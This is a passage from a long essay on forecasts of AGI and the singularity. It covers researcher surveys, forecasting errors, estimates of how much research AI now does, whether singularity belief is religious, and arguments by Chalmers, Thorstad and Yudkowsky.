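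Later work overturned the comparison between experts and non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column. They thought it recorded whether the forecaster was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority. As a result, five people, including Good and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake. When Armstrong recounted with better categories, the groups did differ. Among people working on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 36% overall.

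Armstrong and Sotala also compared fifteen predictions that had already failed with the rest. The two groups looked much alike, so they suspected that newer predictions shared the same faults. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that only predictions of a short wait had had time to fail. Someone who said in 1990 that AI would take ten years had been proved wrong by 2012, but someone who said fifty years could not yet have been proved wrong. A set of failed predictions will therefore contain too many short waits, whatever methods the forecasters used.

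About a third of forecasters chose a date roughly 10 to 25 years away, but this does not show they were wrong. The median date in the original collection was 2030, which looks rather good today. That is partly luck, because the median combines forecasts from very different decades, including several predictions that had already failed.

### What AI researchers told surveys

People who publish a prediction usually have something exciting to say, while surveys also reach researchers who would not have volunteered a date. AI Impacts found that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, presents the largest series of surveys. It covers 738 researchers questioned in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and compares their answers with a similar survey from 2016. All the respondents had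 recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance that machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for "every task" moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and then thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. But of 18 specific tasks that the 2016 survey had asked about, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys.

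The wording of the question made a bigger difference than any of this. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, since occupations are made up of tasks, yet the 2023 dates for the two were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how likely a milestone was by a given year, and the other half in which year it would reach a given probability. For "every task", the first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. Quoting 2047 as what AI researchers believe is therefore unwise. The thirteen-year move is better evidence, because it compares answers to the same questions.

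One of the researchers' smaller predictions has already proved wrong by about 28 years. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026.

### Too slow instead of too fast

For decades, forecasters usually expected AI too soon. In October, Todd scored 18 months of recent forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months took six to eighteen months.

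| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

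Todd had been more bullish than most people on both tests. He had given AI only a 7% chance of the mathematical breakthrough by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible. Among the few who expected such results was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose forecast the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have transformed the economy. Todd was too optimistic about revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

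The underestimates are recent, and some groups made smaller ones. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same group was close on most of the other tests but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which covers hacking. In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had fallen short of the very fast scenario he had thought possible.

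Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so low scores can hide fast progress. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts then improved. This counts against the idea that change has already become too fast to foresee, because forecasters who all err in the same direction can adjust.

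The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has revised its dates repeatedly. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. By February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's speed. In August the group raised that estimate to 70–90%.

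Its members also forecast when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The first two rows of the table come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and the third comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

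| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

These medians hide a lot of uncertainty. In August, Lifland still gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would come after October 2070.

Less than three months later, the whole group changed its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly that a company would do better with only AIs as researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This was a very large change for Lifland, who now expected a harder milestone more than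 two years before the date he had given in August for an easier one.

Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do. METR thought Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. However, METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and one near the low end would be much less surprising under the group's model. The group's simpler methods, which extend recent trends, still give dates between July 2027 and mid 2028, but several of them also rely on figures from Anthropic.

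Other people have moved in the same direction. According to the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He means a system with the full range of human mental abilities, and has suggested testing whether an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). These predictions refer to different events, so their dates are not directly comparable.

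### How much AI research AI now does

Most of the newest forecasts depend on recursive self-improvement, and AI companies have begun to measure its progress. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

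A quarter of the work is less than it may seem. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. The last few tasks that need people therefore matter far more than the first quarter. (AI also speeds up work that people lead, which is one way METR's estimate could be higher than 1.35.)

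If AI doubled the speed of research and then kept it there, every later milestone would come sooner, but progress would not keep accelerating as it would in an intelligence explosion. New ideas may also get harder to find, and experiments have to wait for chips. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that, before counting any help from AI, progress would slow because computing power and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly.

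Past forecasts can't settle whether an intelligence explosion will happen, because nobody has seen AI research continue without people. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 were divided, and the median respondent gave about an even chance that the argument for an explosion was broadly correct. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people in every profession within two years of machines matching them at every task, and a 60% chance within thirty years. These researchers had expected progress in mathematics to come much later than it did, so they may be making the same mistake here. But machines can get quick feedback on whether their mathematics is right, while much AI research requires long and expensive experiments.

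### What people do when a date passes

The famous account of a failed prediction is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said that beings from other planets had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the believers. Neither the flood nor the saucers came. According to the book, Martin then announced that the group's faith had spared the world, and members who had avoided publicity began to look for converts. *When Prophecy Fails* attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with the facts. The belief would feel less foolish if members could persuade others to join.

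Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed archives to argue that the book's account is false and that the researchers knew it. The group had looked for converts well before the date, and afterwards Martin recanted and the group broke up. The researchers had also interfered by inventing psychic messages and, in Riecken's case, posing as a spiritual authority. If Kelly is right, the book is poor evidence of how believers behave when left alone. Critics who expect AI forecasters to believe harder after a failed prediction would need evidence from the forecasters' own behaviour.

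So far, many forecasters have revised their dates openly. In 1962 Good guessed that the machine would come in 1978, but three years later he said only that it would probably come before the end of the century. *AI 2027* moved its dates later and then earlier, giving numbers and reasons each time. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, up from five, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

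Two other forecasters have hardly changed their dates, so their predictions have not kept AI a constant twenty years away. Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999. At the end of 2011, Legg wrote that his best guess for human-level AI had a mean of 2028, which was then 17 years away and is now just over one year away.

People who change their date every few months will always have a recent forecast that looks good, so a fair score would count each forecast for as long as its author held it. If a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, Kokotajlo should get credit for the original scenario and lose some for the months when he expected only an automated coder by late 2029. If it doesn't arrive, he and his colleagues can say their forecast assumed that nobody would deliberately slow down. They are also asking companies to pause, and if companies do, nobody may ever find out whether the forecast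 was right.

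## Is the singularity a religious story, and would that discredit it?

Some people skip the forecasts and dismiss the singularity because it sounds like religion. They seldom spell out their reasoning, but it needs four steps:

1. Predictions of the singularity have the form of apocalyptic religion.
2. They have this form because they descend from apocalyptic religion, or because they meet the same needs.
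3. Beliefs formed in this way do not track the truth.
4. We should therefore trust the predictions less.

"Apocalyptic" here means having the form of ancient Jewish and Christian writings, such as the Book of Revelation, which reveal that this world will soon end and a better one begin. Scholars who compare the singularity with these writings don't generally conclude that the resemblance discredits it, so anyone who does needs a further argument. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, thinks that promises of superintelligence shape public discussion "whether or not they are plausible". Mareš (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, is interested in how the singularity works as a myth, whether or not it ever occurs.

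### How close the resemblance is

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) attributes three main features to early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of people so they could live there in purified bodies. He found the same features in popular science books by Kurzweil and by the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose *Mind Children* (1988) proposed copying human minds into machines.

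| Feature | Ancient version | Modern version | In their words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Good people suffer under the forces of evil | Minds learn slowly, forget, and die with their bodies | Moravec on death: "wanton loss of knowledge and function" |
| A new world | God founds a kingdom free of evil | Intelligence spreads through the universe | Kurzweil on the future of matter: "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence" |
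| Purified bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | People move their minds into machines | Kurzweil: "a virtual body will do just fine" |

The likeness goes further than these three features. Moravec and Kurzweil both expect future minds to bring back the dead as detailed simulations, and both treat the whole process as inevitable, much as ancient writers thought God had fixed events in advance. Some of today's company heads make similar promises. "We can cure all human diseases. We can build new realities," Altman wrote on Twitter in 2022. In 2016 he saw no reason to doubt that hardware able to replicate his brain would exist in about thirteen years, or 2029, the year Kurzweil gives for human-level AI.

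But the comparison fails in some important ways. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) points out that an apocalypse is, strictly speaking, a written account of a divine revelation. Kurzweil bases his prediction on a mechanism, the exponential growth of computing, rather than on a revelation from a god. Anyone can check whether chips are still improving at the rate his prediction requires, whereas Revelation gives its readers nothing comparable to measure.

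Apocalyptic writers are also sure how the story ends, because they believe God cannot lose. AI leaders often say they don't know how it will end. In 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky, who once looked forward to the singularity, now expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless people stop building it. A book extract published by ThePrint uses "eschatological" for stories in which the world ends and no better one follows. By that standard, Yudkowsky's prediction lacks the most important part of an apocalypse, which is the better world afterward.

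Many other predictions have none of Geraci's three features. When Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate the year when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, they don't mention heaven or new bodies. So the claim about form is largely true of Moravec and Kurzweil, partly true of Altman, and false of much ordinary forecasting.

### Looser comparisons

Mareš looks for the structure of myth in general and finds four motifs. The first is prophecy, such as Vinge's announcement that the human era would end. The second is an identity crisis, as people lose their exclusive position. Altman described his own in 2016: "I let the idea of our uniqueness go". The third is a "liminal" phase, in which people have stopped being one thing but have not yet become another. Altman's phrase "on the eve of the singularity" fits this well. The last is salvation, which Kurzweil pictures as the universe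 "waking up".

These motifs are general enough to fit a leaflet about retirement that gives a date, warns readers that they may miss their professional identity, describes some awkward months of adjustment, and promises contentment. Mareš took the idea of a liminal phase from the anthropologist Victor Turner, who applied it to many kinds of passage between stages of life. Finding all four motifs in a prediction therefore shows only that it describes a big change for people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, Crockford (2021) stretches a concept in a similar way and acknowledges that she uses "millenarianism" in a looser sense.

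In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) compare AI leaders to the prophets of the Hebrew Bible, who appeared in times of crisis with words of both doom and salvation. They think AI leaders now do the same, mostly without realising where the pattern comes from. The historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that AI might turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness" resembles Jeremiah's account of looking to the heavens, "and they had no light". Two Hebrew titles for a prophet come from verbs of seeing, and Altman also used a verb of seeing when he said in a 2022 interview that "we'll see in the coming years" language models good enough to challenge Google.

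Harari's line does sound like Jeremiah, but Altman's sounds like an ordinary remark about next year, and Lagerkvist and colleagues admit that it may seem commonplace. They answer that what matters is who is speaking, but that makes Altman's position the evidence rather than his words. Their test also seems hard for a leader to fail. When Harari denies that he is a prophet, they reply that Amos denied it too. They gathered part of their material by searching for texts that combined AI with words like "apocalypse" and "end times". They say they didn't aim for a complete survey, so their examples can't show how often AI leaders talk like this.

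Their article ends by connecting the two readings of the singularity through the Hebrew Bible, which gives three signs of a false prophet: he speaks for the wrong god, the god he names did not send him, or his predictions fail. The last sign is checked against outcomes, much as forecasts are scored. Ancient Israelites evidently thought that someone speaking as a prophet could be right or wrong about what happened next.

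Way of the Future took the comparison with religion literally. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, founded it in California in 2015 as a non-profit religious corporation to promote "the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". It taught that a superintelligent AI could count as a deity, and that worshipping it would help people live in harmony with machines. Levandowski closed the church in 2021 and gave away its funds of about $170,000, unchanged since 2017. He reopened it in 2023, saying that "a couple thousand people" wanted a spiritual connection with AI through it. Some commentators had wondered whether the church was a joke or a way to save tax.

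Way of the Future has a doctrine, a leader and an object of worship, so we can call it religious without a theory of hidden motifs. Its small size suggests that few people who expect a superintelligence want to worship one. Its members could still be right about the future of machines, because a religious group can make accurate predictions if it uses sound methods.

### Resemblance, descent and need

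Two stories can resemble each other because one author borrowed from the other, because both authors had the same needs, or by chance. People who compare the singularity with religion often fail to distinguish these explanations, although each requires different evidence.

A shared wish to escape death and illness doesn't show that predictions of the singularity descend from Christian ones, since people everywhere have that wish. To show descent, a historian needs a more unusual similarity, one unlikely to have arisen independently, or a record of who read whom. Scholars use the same reasoning when they look for shared mistakes to tell whether a scribe copied one manuscript from another. Two scribes may well write the same correct word independently, but they rarely make the same odd mistake.

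Geraci and Robinson think Revelation obviously influenced Moravec's two-stage vision of the future. In Revelation, the saints reign with Christ for a thousand years before this world passes away and the New Jerusalem appears. In Moravec's vision, robots first give people a "comfortable tribalism", a life of ease that Geraci compares to the Garden of Eden, and only later do people leave their bodies behind. But an engineer who had never read the Bible might put the stages in the same order, because useful robots are easier to build than copies of minds.

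The historian David Noble made the broadest case for religious descent in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He traced Western enthusiasm for technology to the Middle Ages, when some Christian thinkers began to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam had lost. His history is good evidence that religious hopes encouraged Western inventors, but it covers so much technology that it does little to distinguish the singularity from other inventions.

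A closer precedent comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who believed that evolution was drawing all minds together towards an "Omega Point", where they would unite with God. Mareš calls Kurzweil's singularity "a kind of equivalent" of the Omega Point, but the resemblance alone does not show that Kurzweil got the idea from Teilhard or one of his readers. The physicist Frank Tipler did borrow Teilhard's term, in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), in which a computer at the end of time resurrects the dead as simulations. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, however, starts from what a machine able to design machines could do and does not depend on Teilhard.

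Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted from studying ancient Christianity that people would want to copy their minds into robots, but he still thinks the wish clearly arises from the apocalyptic tradition. If he is right, the wish should be weaker where that tradition is weaker, and his own comparisons with Japan and India can help test this.

To support the claim about needs, researchers would have to show, for example, that those who fear death most are most likely to expect the singularity, or that believers lose interest when someone persuades them that it won't make them immortal. There is some evidence of this kind for individuals. Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest" and hopes to recreate his dead father. Krüger, a scholar of religion, studied the wider hope of living on as software in *Virtual Immortality* (2021). Mareš, who draws on Krüger, notes that such people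 hope to save a digital copy of the self, which would last only as long as somebody maintained the computers. This hope meets the same need as belief in heaven.

In the most direct test of the idea, Armstrong and Sotala found little sign that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Predictions of extinction are also hard to explain as comfort. In an essay that Geraci and Robinson introduce, the anthropologist Beth Singler traces both hope and despair about AI to anxiety. She may be right about the psychology, but if hopeful and hopeless predictions both count as meeting the same need, no prediction could count against the theory.

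Kurzweil and Moravec probably inherited some of their images and hopes from religion, but there is much less reason to think that everyone who expects superintelligence did.

### What a bad origin proves

The chemist August Kekulé said he found the ring structure of benzene in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. To conclude for that reason that benzene cannot be a ring would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of calling a claim false because of where it came from. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but other chemists tested the ring structure and found good evidence for it.

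A debunking argument holds that a belief deserves less trust because what caused it has no connection with its truth. Suppose a man in London believes that it is raining in Lima because his coin came up heads. The coin would have landed the same way in dry weather, so his belief gives us no reason to think that Lima is either rainy or dry. A successful debunking argument removes one reason for believing something and leaves all the other reasons for and against it unchanged.

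Claims about religion can discredit the prediction of a singularity only to a limited extent. If Kurzweil's hopes would have led him to predict it whatever the facts were, his confidence is not evidence for it, and people who believed it only because he did should believe it less. People who believed it because they had studied the growth of computing would still have to judge it by that growth, which his hopes did not cause.

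It is also doubtful that religious motives generally lead people to false beliefs about technology. In his history, Noble found religious hopes around both nuclear weapons and space flight, yet the bombs exploded and the rockets reached the Moon. Such hopes may explain why engineers start a project, but engineers learn whether the machine works by testing it. Geraci agrees that most Western robotics does not depend on the promises of Moravec and Kurzweil. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed these ideas.

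The debunking argument is much stronger for claims that nobody can test. Moravec and Kurzweil say that a copied mind would be the same person, because a person is a pattern and the pattern would survive. An experimenter could confirm that the copy had your memories and insisted that it was you, but it would insist on this whether or not you had died in the process. Someone who badly wants to live forever will find the pattern theory attractive even if it is false, and no observation will correct them. Their confidence in it deserves less weight than their confidence in predictions about chips, which can be publicly proved wrong.

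### Chalmers's argument

A debunking argument would matter more if religion were the only source of support for the singularity. Chalmers set out a case whose premises anyone can inspect. He calls a machine "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

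1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also requires that no obstacle, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build such machines, stop people or machines from using their abilities.

Chalmers argues that AI will arrive, based partly on evolution. A process without foresight produced human intelligence, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. He also argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely.

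Whether human-level AI (AI) leads to AI beyond human level (AI+) depends on how it is built. Making a brain simulation more accurate only brings it closer to the original brain, so a perfect simulation of an average mind would still be average. But if engineers reach human level with a program that learns, they can probably improve the program, as they do with nearly all software, or train it for longer.

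The step to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers admits that returns might diminish. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence will never rise more than about 21% above the starting point.

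Chalmers's argument for the singularity does not rely on God, prophecy or an afterlife. The belief that the mind is not physical, which many religious people hold, would even count against it, since engineers might be unable to reproduce such a mind. Chalmers also promises much less than Kurzweil. He points out that an ability will grow explosively only if it is linked to the ability to design better machines, and that such a link is more plausible for doing science than for being happy, so someone could accept all his premises without expecting a paradise.

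Chalmers's timeline was also unexciting. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He gave human-level AI a little over an even chance of arriving by 2100.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues against Chalmers without relying on a comparison with religion. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then improve quickly for long enough to leave people far behind.

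One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more money and hired far more people. Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and that chip makers are running into physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom.

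He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

Thorstad objects that Chalmers offers very little support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person and says that a relatively small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing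 and still couldn't have designed a computer.

Thorstad is right that one example cannot support a claim about dozens of generations of machines. But his chess evidence is weaker than it looks. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of winning. The history of chips supports both sides. Ideas became much harder to find, but progress continued because the number of researchers grew fast enough. In an intelligence explosion, the extra researchers would be AI systems, and the question is whether their number and ability would grow faster than the problems got harder.

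Readers can judge this dispute without asking whether Kurzweil resembles a prophet, because claims about religion don't help predict how productive machines will be at research.

### The record of failed apocalypses

A critic can also argue from the track record of similar beliefs, without making any claim about their causes. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a LessWrong contributor who writes as taw argued that it is usually best to predict an outcome by looking at how similar cases turned out. Belief in the singularity, taw argued, belongs with "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", which have a "consistent 0% success rate".

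In the comments, Yudkowsky put taw's scepticism in another class, beliefs that "the future will be just like the past", and gave it a success rate of zero too. He expanded on his objection in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. Past cases are an excellent guide when they closely resemble the new one. If a student finished the last three essays only a day or two before the deadline, we should expect the next one to be finished just as late, even if the student plans to finish it eight days early. For the singularity, people can choose very different sets of past cases. The economist Robin Hanson chose the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of faster growth. From these he estimated that in the next such period the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky called this exchange of rival comparisons "reference class tennis".

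He was right that a base rate should not end the discussion, but it is a reasonable place to start. None of the roughly 280 dated doomsday predictions on Shendruk's list came true. Nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of human extinction, but people living in a predicted paradise could easily have written down who predicted it. Many prophets have promised a paradise, and none has arrived when predicted.

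Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 280 failed predictions, the chance that the next one comes true is therefore 1 in 282, or about 0.35%, which gives odds of 1 to 281. We can then use Bayes' rule to account for specific evidence, by multiplying the odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the prediction were true than if it were false.

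The evidence in this example is real, but the multipliers are invented.

| Evidence | Multiplier | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The record of failed predictions only | | 0.35% |
| AI solves famous open problems in mathematics | 10 | 3.4% |
| AI leads about a quarter of the research at a leading AI company | 5 | 15% |
| AI progress at that company doubles in speed | 4 | 42% |

Together the three pieces of evidence multiply the odds by 200, enough to turn a remote possibility into a serious one. A sceptic who thinks AI could easily have done all this without a singularity on the way might use a multiplier of 2 each time, which would give a probability of 2.8%. The last two rows may also overlap, because a company whose AI does more of the research will progress faster. If the last row adds nothing new, the probability stays at 15%.

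Dorothy Martin also had evidence for her flood, in messages she believed came from other planets. She would presumably have received them whether or not a flood was coming, so their multiplier is 1 and the probability remains 0.35%. This calculation is the debunking argument in numerical form, and it works against Martin because all her evidence came from a source with no connection to floods. The argument fails against anyone whose evidence would have looked different if machines had stopped improving.

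Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence fits this calculation, since he calls a claim "extraordinary" when its initial probability is low. To raise odds of 1 to 281 to an even chance, the evidence has to be 281 times more likely if the prediction is true than if it is false. Starting from a different record of predictions would change how strong the evidence has to be. Chalmers suggests a record closer to the subject, the long series of optimistic predictions by AI pioneers, and he grants that their failure should make us more cautious.

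### The comfort of expecting little change

People who try to discredit a belief by pointing to its causes should also examine the causes of the opposite belief. Many people have strong reasons to hope that AI won't change much. A translator with twenty years left on a mortgage would like to think that clients will always want a human. A mathematician who trained for a decade would like that training to stay valuable. Anyone who expects next year to resemble this one can put off some difficult decisions.

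In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing listed an objection he called "heads in the sand", which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope they can't. He thought people liked to believe that humanity was superior to the rest of creation, and he connected this feeling with the popularity of the theological objection, that God gives immortal souls only to human beings.

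Scepticism about the singularity can therefore have religious roots too. In the first chapter of Genesis, God makes human beings in his own image and gives them dominion over all other living things. Lagerkvist and colleagues see a resemblance to that passage in Harari's hope that people will keep control of AI. Someone who feels sure that no machine could ever rank above humans may owe that feeling to the same book that gave Kurzweil some of his images. A religious origin doesn't make the sceptic wrong, for the same reasons it didn't make Kurzweil wrong.

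Scholars of religion have written at length about why Kurzweil expects so much of AI, but much less about the reasons behind cautious predictions. In 2008, for example, IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a large engineers' association, published a special report on the singularity with contributions from well-known neuroscientists, roboticists, philosophers and economists. According to Geraci's summary, most of them agreed that a computer could in principle equal the human brain, but almost all thought this was centuries away at the earliest. Eighteen years later, AI is proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and that estimate looks very hard to defend.

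People who expect continuity are usually right, since most years are much like the year before. But this expectation doesn't help them predict the exceptions, because they feel it just as strongly when a great change is close. Many Europeans in the spring of 1914 looked forward to an ordinary summer, as they would have if no war had been coming.

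## What the story says human life is for

People need a belief about what matters before they can use a prediction about machines to decide how to live. Similarly, a forecast that the ice on a lake will melt in March matters only to people who care about the ice, such as skaters, who should go in February. People who predict superintelligence often leave their belief about what matters unstated, so the purpose they give human life seems to follow from the facts alone. To find the unstated belief, a reader can suppose that the forecast is wrong and ask how much of that purpose remains.

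### A part in the history of the universe

Kurzweil gives people the grandest purpose. *The Six Epochs* (The Kurzweil Library, 2005), the first chapter of his book from that year, divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to what stores and processes information.

| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of nerve cells |
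| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Minds that are partly biological and partly machine |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere |

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns links his epochs. For example, DNA built brains, and brains designed computers. The singularity begins with the fifth epoch. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth, which he calls "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe". When he asks what will still be human after the merger with machines, he answers that ours is the species that tries to go beyond its limits. People who merge would therefore be doing what people have always done.

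The story rests on a factual premise, that intelligence will spread in this way, and a value premise, that this is good and people should want to take part. Kurzweil argues at length for the first but mostly assumes the second. But a cosmic trend gives people a purpose only if they already think its outcome is good. Many physicists expect the universe to eventually become unable to support life, for example, and very few people conclude that they should help bring that about.

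Even if machines never surpassed us, people who share Kurzweil's love of knowledge and invention would have as much reason as before to write a symphony or cure a disease. They would lose only the assurance that the universe was bound to develop in their favor. Kurzweil is less certain of that than the word "destiny" suggests, since he also writes that the singularity will make us better able to act on destructive impulses.

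### Building the successor

Kurzweil expects the next epoch to come whatever people do. Yudkowsky, at about twenty, concluded that people should devote their lives to bringing it about. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he wrote that "our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors". His argument for the forecast was hasty, since he thought nobody would deny that something smarter than people might appear within a few million years, and that anyone who granted this "may as well accept" that it would almost certainly happen within their own lifetime.

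He put more effort into the value premise. In a mailing-list message two years earlier, Yudkowsky (1997) had hoped to engineer a goal so objective that it would justify itself. In the FAQ he asked a more practical question, "Why should I get up in the morning?" (quoted in the LessWrong post *Real meaning of life has been found*).

His reasoning ran roughly as follows. Either something really matters or nothing does. If nothing does, no choice is better than any other, so we can ignore that case. If something does, a superintelligence is more likely than we are to find out what it is, so we should build one. Let p be the probability that something matters, and A the advantage of building a superintelligence if it does. The expected advantage is

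p × A + (1 − p) × 0 = pA

which is positive however small p is, as long as p is above zero. Superintelligence thus became an interim meaning of life, something to work for until a better mind found the real one.

The argument fails if A is negative. A machine could discover what matters and not care about it, or destroy it while pursuing something else. The real purpose of life might also be something people already do and the machine would end. The formula can't rule any of this out because it assumes greater intelligence brings better goals.

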